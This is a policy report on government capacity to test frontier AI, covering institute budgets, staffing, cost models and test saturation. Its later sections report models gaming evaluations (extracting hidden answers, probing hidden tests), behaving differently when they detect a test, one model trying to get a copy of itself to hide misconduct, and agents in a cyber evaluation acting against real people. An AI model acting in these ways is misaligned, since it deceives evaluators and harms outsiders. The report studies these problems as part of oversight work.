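The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests cars itself by crashing them into walls with dummies inside, then publishes the data and sets safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. American oversight of AI currently does not work this way. Developers share information voluntarily, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

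The drug model works because scientists broadly agree on what a good clinical trial looks like, but they have no such agreement on how to test frontier models. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that assessing some aspects of AI was "more an art than a science". If a regulator cannot specify a convincing test, the developer will choose the test and has little reason to make it demanding. AI developers also keep changing their products, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval.

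An agency that runs crash tests can buy the car. Those who govern AI can similarly buy access to a public model and attack its safeguards, much as Whittlestone and Clark proposed. They cite a successful precedent in face recognition. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM changed its system in response. The following year NIST, the US standards institute, tested more than a hundred systems and found that performance differed widely between demographic groups. Gender Shades had built on data and methods from NIST, so public research also helped independent critics.

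Buying an AI product, however, doesn't give a governing body access to unreleased models. Testing what a model can do is also harder than crash-testing a car, because a poor choice of tools or instructions can make a dangerous model look weak.

A mixture of the two approaches suits frontier AI best. Developers should run and pay for most routine tests, since they have the computing power and know their models. For severe harms such as biological attacks, the governor should design the crucial tests and run some of them itself before release. It also needs its own investigators for serious accidents, because a company's account of its own failure is especially likely to be self-serving.

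### The research needed to judge other people's results

Even a governor that left all testing to developers would need some research capacity. Suppose officials believe there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer runs a test and finds nothing. If the test would detect the ability with probability *s* and never gives a false alarm, the remaining chance that the model is dangerous is

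0.2(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.2*s*)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a test finds no sign of it. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, the chance falls to about 2%. If it detects the ability only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 17%. A clean result can therefore be reassuring or almost worthless, depending on the detection rate, *s*. A governor can estimate *s* through research, either by applying the test to a model known to have the ability or by asking a second team to try harder to elicit it from the new model.

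Checking for careless or selective reporting takes less work. If 10% of a developer's results are wrong and the governor repeats 20 of them at random, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9^20). Repeating tests does not help if every result has the same flaw, for example because the developer never gave the model suitable tools. The repeated tests would have that flaw too, so the governor would need people who can design a better test.

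A government needs a small team for each kind of severe harm, with enough computing power and model access to repeat and improve on important tests. It does not need to match the developers' research departments. For lesser risks, such as poor advice from a homework chatbot, staff who can read outside research critically are probably enough. Contractors can supply some of the expertise in both cases, but someone in government must be able to judge whether their tests are sound.

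## How much research capacity governors have, and how much they would need

UK AISI has roughly nine times the annual budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, although most leading developers are American. The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either, but only about 40 people work in its unit that supervises the most capable models.

| Body | Money | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (2025–26) | £66m a year, about $89m | over 100 technical staff; about 250 people in total in August 2025 | priority access to public computing worth over £1.5bn |
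| CAISSI (2026) | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | less than a third of UK AISI's | – |
| EU AI Office (June to October 2026) | €46.5m in early funding | 125 to 145, including 35 to 40 in the safety unit | – |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The figures for the British budget, technical staff and computing come from the AI Security Institute itself. The institute's total headcount and the European budget come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The dollar figure in the table is converted at that article's rate of $135 million to £100 million.

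### Why published figures differ

Press reports put the British budget at about six or eight times the American one. ABC News counts only the $10 million that CAISI gets each year, which makes the British budget about eight times as large. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of the loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, which makes UK AISI's budget almost six times as large. The loan covered the fiscal years up to September 2026, so $10 million is the better figure now. Congress gave the centre that amount in three successive fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over roughly the same period, the best time horizon rose from a few minutes to at least 16 hours.

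CAISSI's budget is part of American public spending on AI measurement. In a letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations put NIST's spending on AI research at $55 million a year, including the $10 million for the centre. Some of the other $45 million may produce methods that CAISSI can use, but it doesn't pay for a team that tests frontier models.

The European totals conflict more. An AFP report in The New Indian Express gave the AI Office around 125 staff in October 2026. But in June, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had told a member of Parliament that it employed more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In August, a Commission official put the number at about 145 (*EU blir världens AI-polis*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS). The October number is probably old, since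 Transformer had already reported more than 125 staff in September 2025.

The Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months later, the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85, with around 30 of them working on the AI Act. The Office took about two years to reach the size announced for its opening.

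Estimates of the safety unit's size are closer together. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico, gives 37. Virkkunen said "over 40". In July, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would have nearly doubled the unit. But according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found only about 40 people there in late September. The 38 may be posts that the Commission had not yet filled, or the Associated Press may have mistaken the existing unit for an expansion.

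The unit also has outside help. Arab48 reports that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair. The panel can supply knowledge that the staff lack, but it advises the Office and doesn't do its daily work. The Office also planned a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

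Few comparable figures exist for Asia, and most date from the founding of each institute. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that it had founded with S$50 million. India set aside about 20 crore rupees, or $2.5 million, for all the work on safe and trusted AI in its national AI programme. Japan's institute borrows people from other public bodies, and China's is a network of existing universities and research institutes, so their capacity is hard to separate from that of the organisations they draw on.

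### Compared with the developers

OpenAI alone spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. That is more than 200 times UK AISI's annual budget and 1,900 times CAISSI's. The comparison is not very informative, because a large part of a developer's research budget goes into building models, which a testing body does not have to do.

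The number of people working on safety is a fairer comparison. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates very roughly that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people, about as many as work at UK AISI. If she is roughly right, a government can match the developers in the number of people who look for dangers. It will have much more trouble matching their computing power and their knowledge of unreleased models.

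UK AISI has access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, which its staff can use to run models whose weights they have, train small models for experiments, and analyse results. This computing is less useful for testing a closed model, which normally runs on its developer's servers.

Developers' publications give some idea of what the institutes achieve with these resources. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI, according to Transformer. UK AISI also has better links to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

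However, the number of findings in system cards is a weak measure of research capacity, because developers choose what to include and CAISI has stopped publishing its own assessments. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's new models a few days before the government restricted those models in June. In 2025, with a small budget, it found the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent described earlier. Judging by the cards, the larger institute seems to contribute more to what the public knows about new models, but it is impossible to tell from them how much of the difference comes from money and how much from access or politics.

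### Rebuilding the $84 million estimate

The most detailed public estimate of what a government needs is the Institute for Progress's model for the American centre. The think tank listed the centre's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, estimated how many staff each would need, and consulted people at leading evaluation organisations. It estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and an equipped version $84 million.

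The limited centre would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and backdoors. It would also write basic standards and meet with outsiders twice a year. The equipped centre would run many more tests, work with the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI projects, and help set up a network for banks and utilities to warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

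The equipped version has four workstreams:

| Workstream | Cost | Posts at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and industry contacts | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total | $52.0m | about 149 |

The Institute for Progress bases its estimate of $350,000 per employee on a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies that salary by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal operations, a ratio it takes from NIST's accounts. It uses the $350,000 figure for every employee, and acknowledges that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

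The model then adds one support post for every six to ten technical posts, 10% of salaries for other overhead, and further percentages for contracting (10%) and computing (8%). The last two apply to the sum of staff and overhead. With *S* for the cost of all staff, the total is

*S* × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × *S*

Each post therefore adds about $454,000 to the budget, rather than $350,000.

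| Cost in $ million | One support post per ten | One support post per six | Support staff needed to reach $84m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Overhead | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Contracting | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Computing | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Total | 74.2 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

(The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

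The stated ratios give a total of $74 million to $79 million. Reaching $84 million would take about 36 support posts, or one for every four technical posts. The think tank may have counted leadership and briefing staff separately, or rounded up, since it describes the total as "up to" $84 million. The difference is too small to discredit the estimate.

The choice of tasks matters more. A governor that only wanted to develop and run evaluations would need just the second and third workstreams, which cost $38.3 million before extras. Adding support staff and the other extras in the same proportions would bring the total to about $62 million. The remaining $22 million pays mainly for tasks such as representing American companies' interests in international standards bodies.

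The institute also describes its budget as comparable to those of similar organisations. The budget is close to UK AISI's $89 million, but this is not independent confirmation, because the institute had compared its estimates with staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies. The agreement shows that the model resembles a body that a government has already built, but not whether such a body is enough to keep up with frontier AI.

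### If testing becomes more expensive

The model's weakest assumption is that spending on computing equals 8% of spending on staff and overhead. Salaries and computing costs can change independently. If developers release models that reason for longer and carry out tasks that take days, the same number of testers will need far more computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, report that the cost of running benchmarks on the newest models grows 3 to 18 times a year. Suppose the equipped centre's computing costs triple each year, at the bottom of that range, while its other costs stay at $78.3 million:

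| Year | Computing | Total, equipped centre | Total, limited centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $5.7m | $84m | $26m |
| After one year | $17m | $95m | $30m |
| After two years | $51m | $130m | $40m |
| After three years | $154m | $232m | $72m |

After about two years and five months, computing would cost more than everything else combined. By the third year, even the limited centre would need almost as much as the equipped one needs at the start. At the top of the range, with costs growing eighteenfold, the equipped centre would need $181 million after one year and about $1.9 billion after two.

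No government would keep increasing its spending at that rate for long, and it wouldn't have to. Testers can run fewer attempts, use a sample of tasks, or save the most expensive tests for models that do well on cheaper ones. But these savings mean less testing. If the computing budget stayed at $5.7 million while the cost of a test run tripled each year, the centre could afford only one twenty-seventh as many runs after three years. An evaluation budget therefore needs a separate line for computing that is reviewed every year, rather than set as a fixed share of payroll.

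The model similarly assumes that the centre will build most of its tests early and then move staff from developing tests to running them. If new AI models make the tests obsolete within a year or two, the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards will have to keep doing that work, and the centre will need to hire others to run the tests.

### The other numbers in the debate

American politicians and analysts have proposed budgets from $20 million to $850 million. At $454,000 per post, the smallest would pay for a centre with about 44 posts and the largest for one with about 1,870.

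| Annual amount | Origin | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | current funding | 22 |
| $20m | House bill on the centre | 44 |
| $26m | limited version of the Institute for Progress model | 57 |
| $28m | budget request for 2027 | 62 |
| $84m | equipped version of the model | 185 |
| $100m | draft federal AI bill | 220 |
| $850m | the UK's share of public spending, applied to the US | 1,870 |

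The House bill authorises $20 million because the House Committee on Appropriations had set that amount as a ceiling, and a procedural rule bars a bill from authorising more. When the science committee debated the bill in June, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, then withdrew it. He said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

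The administration's request for 2027 is close to the limited version of the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The Institute for Progress gives $27 million, but Gates and Szakal are NIST officials, so their figure is safer to use. The administration prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. That would make it harder for NIST to pay for CAISSI by moving money from its other work, which is one of the think tank's suggestions. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take $69 million, or more than 9% of the reduced laboratory budget, and NIST would have to take it from scientists already facing cuts.

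The $850 million figure is what the United States would spend if its testing centre received the same share of the government budget as the British one. It reflects fairness or ambition rather than need, because testing a new model costs about the same in Washington as in London, whatever the size of the government budget. A country with more developers to supervise may need a larger centre, but it is unlikely to need ten times the staff of UK AISI.

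In Europe the debate is about staff numbers. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts sent the Commission an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030, compared with the 36 now in the supervising team. In 2025 the Commission had planned to expand to about 160 people, but across the whole AI Office. According to Dagens PS, supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, and Voss already wanted over 200 in December 2024.

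None of these European numbers has a published breakdown like the American one, but the current team is clearly understaffed. The Commission has identified four serious threats: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. If the 36 staff were divided equally, each threat would have nine people, including managers and lawyers. They must also deal with developers whose models pose several of these risks at once. With 160 staff, each threat would have about 40 people, enough for a research team as well as people to negotiate with companies and prepare cases. The think tanks' target date is harder to defend than their staffing target, because growing from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030 means adding about 28 people a year while developers could release several more generations of models.

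### What other regulators cost, and who pays

Regulators of older dangerous technologies are much larger. In the mid-2020s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed about 2,800 people, or roughly 30 for each of the country's 94 working commercial reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration had more than 7,000 in its aviation safety organisation alone. The Food and Drug Administration had over 18,000, although many dealt with food, medical devices or tobacco.

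AI may not need thousands of public researchers, despite these numbers. Nuclear inspectors have to visit many separate plants, and aviation officials oversee airlines, pilots and repair shops across the country. A frontier model runs on the developer's servers, so one team can examine it for all its users. The nearest equivalent to an AI evaluation is certifying a new type of aircraft, which happens before the manufacturer sells any. If governments later had to inspect hospitals, banks and schools that use AI, they would need far more people, but most would be inspectors rather than researchers.

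Older regulators offer useful examples of how to pay for expertise. US law requires the nuclear regulator to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it supervises. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992, and the fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Fees cover about two thirds of the cost of regulating human drugs. In aviation, the European agency gets more than half of its income from fees, while the American agency depends mainly on taxes on tickets and fuel.

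AI developers could easily afford the same arrangement. The whole $84 million would be about 0.4% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, and several companies would share it. A fee could also grow with the computing needed to test each model, without legislators having to increase a yearly appropriation.

Fees also carry risks. Drug companies get review deadlines in return for their fees, which pressures the agency to finish quickly. An AI governor would also lose income if a company withdrew from its market. Congress could reduce both problems by setting the fee in law and basing it on a company's size, with no discount for a favourable result.

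### Money, pay rules and scarce talent

CAISI's first constraint is money. Its $10 million would pay for about 22 posts at the Institute for Progress's rates, so better recruitment rules alone could not produce a team of 185. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants people to join the government temporarily, for "tours of duty".

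Once the money arrived, pay and hiring rules would begin to matter, and they may be harder to change than the amount of funding. Obernolte's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and he withdrew an amendment that would have removed the limit. NIST can pay senior scientists more than the general scale allows, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars a year. If 30 senior posts at the equipped centre cost $1 million each instead of $350,000, it would need another $19.5 million, a little under a quarter of its budget. That would not match the best private offers, but it would narrow the gap for people who want to work in public service.

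The European evidence suggests that pay and hiring rules are the main obstacles to staffing. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but the official's figure of 145 for August 2026 suggests that it missed this target. Recent vacancies offered $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Candidates waited for months, and some took other jobs. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans for another 53 posts, but these won't help much if the Office cannot fill them quickly.

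The Commission was also slow to fill the Office's leadership posts. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* warned that, more than 100 days after setting up the Office, the Commission had appointed neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The unit had no permanent head until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecommunications policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. A good administrator can run such a unit if specialists advise him, which makes the adviser's post especially important. Applications for that post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in September 2025.

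UK AISI shows that governments can avoid many of these problems. It can pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts. Its founders designed it to work like a startup inside government. Within three months it had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, and it grew to about 250 staff in around two years. At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025.

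Those moves also show why the British success may be hard to repeat everywhere, since a researcher who moves from Brussels to London does not add to the world's supply of researchers. An American centre with 185 people, a European team of 160 and the existing British institute would together need about 600 people. That is more than the industry's safety staff now, if Olson's estimate is right. Many of the 600 could be engineers, biologists, security specialists or lawyers with no experience at an AI company, but people to lead the evaluations would be in short supply.

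The supply of skilled researchers is likely to become the main constraint once several governments have money and flexible pay rules. Fellowships and training programmes would increase that supply, but only after a year or more. The Institute for Progress proposes a NIST foundation that could pay for fellowships with money from industry and philanthropy. Australia may soon compete for the same researchers, since ADM+S reports that participants at the country's AI Safety Forum strongly supported a much larger budget for the national institute.

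### When more staff stop helping

The value of another employee depends on the job. Suppose developers release 20 important models a year, and a governor tests each of them for four serious risks. If five people spend three weeks on each risk, the work takes

20 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 person-weeks

At 44 working weeks a year, this comes to about 27 full-time testers. These inputs are illustrative, but the result is not far from the 39 posts the Institute for Progress assigns to monitoring and running evaluations. Once every important model gets a thorough test, hiring another hundred testers would add little.

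If four models come out in the same month, however, the governor needs 80 people for three weeks, nearly three times the average. Employing all 80 permanently would be wasteful. The governor could instead train staff who normally develop tests to help run them, or keep contracts with outside teams that it can call on at short notice.

Checking developers' work also has diminishing returns. In the earlier example, repeating 20 results gave an 88% chance of finding an error. Repeating another 20 raises that chance only to about 99%, so after the first 20 the governor would learn more from a new kind of test.

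The Institute for Progress thinks the number of people working on open research problems, such as hidden backdoors and resistance to attacks, could grow well beyond its estimate before the returns fell much. It keeps its estimate low because universities and private groups can do much of this research. It also assigns few people to general capability tests because companies already run them well.

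Larger teams can also cover more than the risks that dominate the news. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that, after the incidents of 2026, the Commission must not put all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. If a staff of 36 assigns a team to investigate a cyberattack, fewer people are left to look at manipulation or discrimination. An AI Office with 160 people could do both if managers protected the time of those working on slower problems.

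More researchers cannot help if officials ignore their results. The American centre's test of the Anthropic model in June apparently had little influence on the decision to restrict access, and there is no reason to think the same result from a team ten times larger would have had more.

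## Whether tests can keep up with the models

Even a well-funded and well-staffed governing body needs tests that work. A test loses value when models solve nearly all of it, when its questions end up in their training data, when its answer key is wrong, or when models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. All of these problems have affected prominent AI tests.

### When models solve almost everything

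METR can only measure a model's time horizon with tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model completes nearly every task, METR can no longer tell from the results at what task length the model's success rate drops to one half, and very different horizons fit the results about equally well.

METR tried to get ahead of this problem in January 2026 by enlarging its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 became more precise, with the upper end of its confidence interval falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central value. But METR acknowledged at the time that few of the tasks were beyond the latest models. Just over three months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached the new collection's 16-hour limit.

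Labour is another bottleneck. An evaluation should take about a day of computing, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. In August 2026, METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

Some of the tasks METR added in November are so open-ended that its researchers had to score the results themselves, Newsroom America reports. Human scoring is slow and partly subjective, but it allows tests to include tasks that a computer can't mark. Naam argues that computer-marked tests favour tidy problems over the messiness of real work. Even with the new tasks, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

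Mathematics tests have also saturated quickly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5% to saturation in about 14 months.

A test can also be too hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scored 12%. All the models scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, so the law scores do not distinguish models that are close to succeeding from those that are far from it.

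### Leaked questions and faulty answers

A model's training data can include published test questions and their solutions. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it solves new problems. Evaluators try to prevent this by keeping questions secret. METR, for example, runs its private tasks on open-weight models only through providers that agree not to keep the data.

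Keeping test questions secret depends on everyone who handles them. Tamindir reports that the GDPx tasks came from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies. Even if none of them leaks a question, they could sell developers very similar tasks, which would raise scores without a matching rise in general ability.

The tests themselves also often contain mistakes. When METR revised its original 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53, together 40% of the collection. Some had confusing instructions, some were easy to cheat on, and others had scoring errors or poor estimates of how long the task would take a person. OpenAI's audits found broken problems in two coding benchmarks. Models score too low when a scoring program rejects correct solutions and too high when they can exploit its flaws.

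### Cheating and the choice of setup

In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

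| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

None of these methods gives the right answer. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for something the task did not ask for. Leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

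It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably the best available judgement, but it has two weaknesses as a basis for governance. The scores came from the company whose model was under review, and the trend is least reliable as evidence when a model breaks it, which is when a warning matters most.

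Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that uses the developer's own technology. The neutral harness is better for comparing companies, but the higher score matters more for judging danger because a determined attacker would also look for the best setup.

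Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra came third on GDPx, but it would have come first if the ranking had excluded cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields in which its safety filters intervened. Evaluators who test only the public version of a model may therefore learn little about what an attacker could do after getting around its filters.

### Models that recognise a test

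A model that detects a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task or withholding information from its users. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers changed the reasoning to remove this awareness, covert actions became more frequent. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model detecting tests, and that part might not carry over to ordinary use.

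Evaluators can look for this problem in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The method works only as long as models write down what they are really considering.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a great deal about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct, but said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result on a behavioural test can mean that a model is safe or that it is good at avoiding detection. A model's awareness of being tested matters less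 for capability tests, because the model cannot fake a successful attack on a well-designed network, although it can fail on purpose.

### UK AISI's cyber tests

UK AISI has followed the frontier in cybersecurity more closely than most bodies that govern AI could. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system. To measure task length, the institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

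In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the tasks models can do become 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the second, almost six times as long. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so the faster trend did not depend on one unusual result.

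Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. The institute could calculate a time horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

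UK AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Two years earlier, according to UK AISI, the best models could barely manage beginner-level cyber tasks (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six out of ten attempts and also solved the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three out of ten. Developers can therefore make a model much more capable without changing its name, and a governing body that tests each product only once will miss the improvement.

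The institute responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

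UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for about ten weeks when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Success rates on the Zero Energy range clearly separated the two generations of models, but they could not show the limits of the newer generation's abilities.

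Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and some standard Windows protections did not work in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models skip the first stage of the attack by disguising their connections as internal ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill in this range, because better tools or a larger budget could improve the results, but it does not hold for attacks on real companies, which may have alert defenders and no such mistake in their network.

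Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said after the test that the newest models could "perhaps likely" break into some British company networks without help, but that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to fix security flaws within hours.

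### Keeping dangerous tests contained

The attack on Hugging Face showed that realistic tests can affect people outside them, and this can happen in government tests too. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses an incident where agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations went beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

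Containment is therefore part of testing capacity, and a governor has to pay for security engineers and monitoring as well as for people who write tests. Containment can also make a test less realistic. The institute had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, but it ran Zero Energy with the internet off (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). An offline model can't look up a new technique, so its score may be too low. When testing the most dangerous abilities, getting a score that is somewhat too low is better than running an experiment that harms outsiders.

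### Do tests last for many years?

The Institute for Progress based its staffing plan for CAISSI on the assumption that finished tests last for many years. The record of recent tests is very different:

| Test | Time until it reached its limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 14 months | best score rose from about 5% to saturation |
| METR's tasks of January 2026 | just over three months | Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours |
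| Zero Energy | solved on first use | two models succeeded in every completed run |

A rough calculation shows why a long-lived test of this kind would be so hard to build. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a human *L* hours, the best model has a time horizon of *h* hours, and the horizon doubles every *d* months. Models will then reach the longest tasks after

*d* × log₂(*L*/*h*)

months. With a current horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of four months, a test that should last two years needs tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. One that should last five years needs tasks of roughly 260 working years. If the doubling time is seven months, the five-year test still needs tasks of about three years each. The trend may not continue for that long, but even the two-year test would be extremely expensive to calibrate, because several experts would have to spend half a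 year on every task.

The assumption is more plausible for other parts of the work. The software that runs the tests can outlast them. In January, METR switched to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI, and got similar results for the same models on the new tasks. Tests for political bias or hidden backdoors in foreign models may also stay useful for longer, since gains in capability alone do not make them obsolete. Developers could still train models to pass them.

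Old tests can also be used to track open-weight models. UK AISI estimates that these models are four to six months behind the frontier, and Haigh expects some of them to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Running Zero Energy on each new open-weight model would show when that happens. This extends the life of a test only by months, and the institute would still need a harder one for the frontier.

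### Renewing the tests

Evaluators can replace tests, and UK AISI is planning a new version of Zero Energy. It will isolate the network better and let models start either outside or inside it, so that the institute can see which stage of an attack a model can manage. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, plans to update its GDPx benchmark every three to six months.

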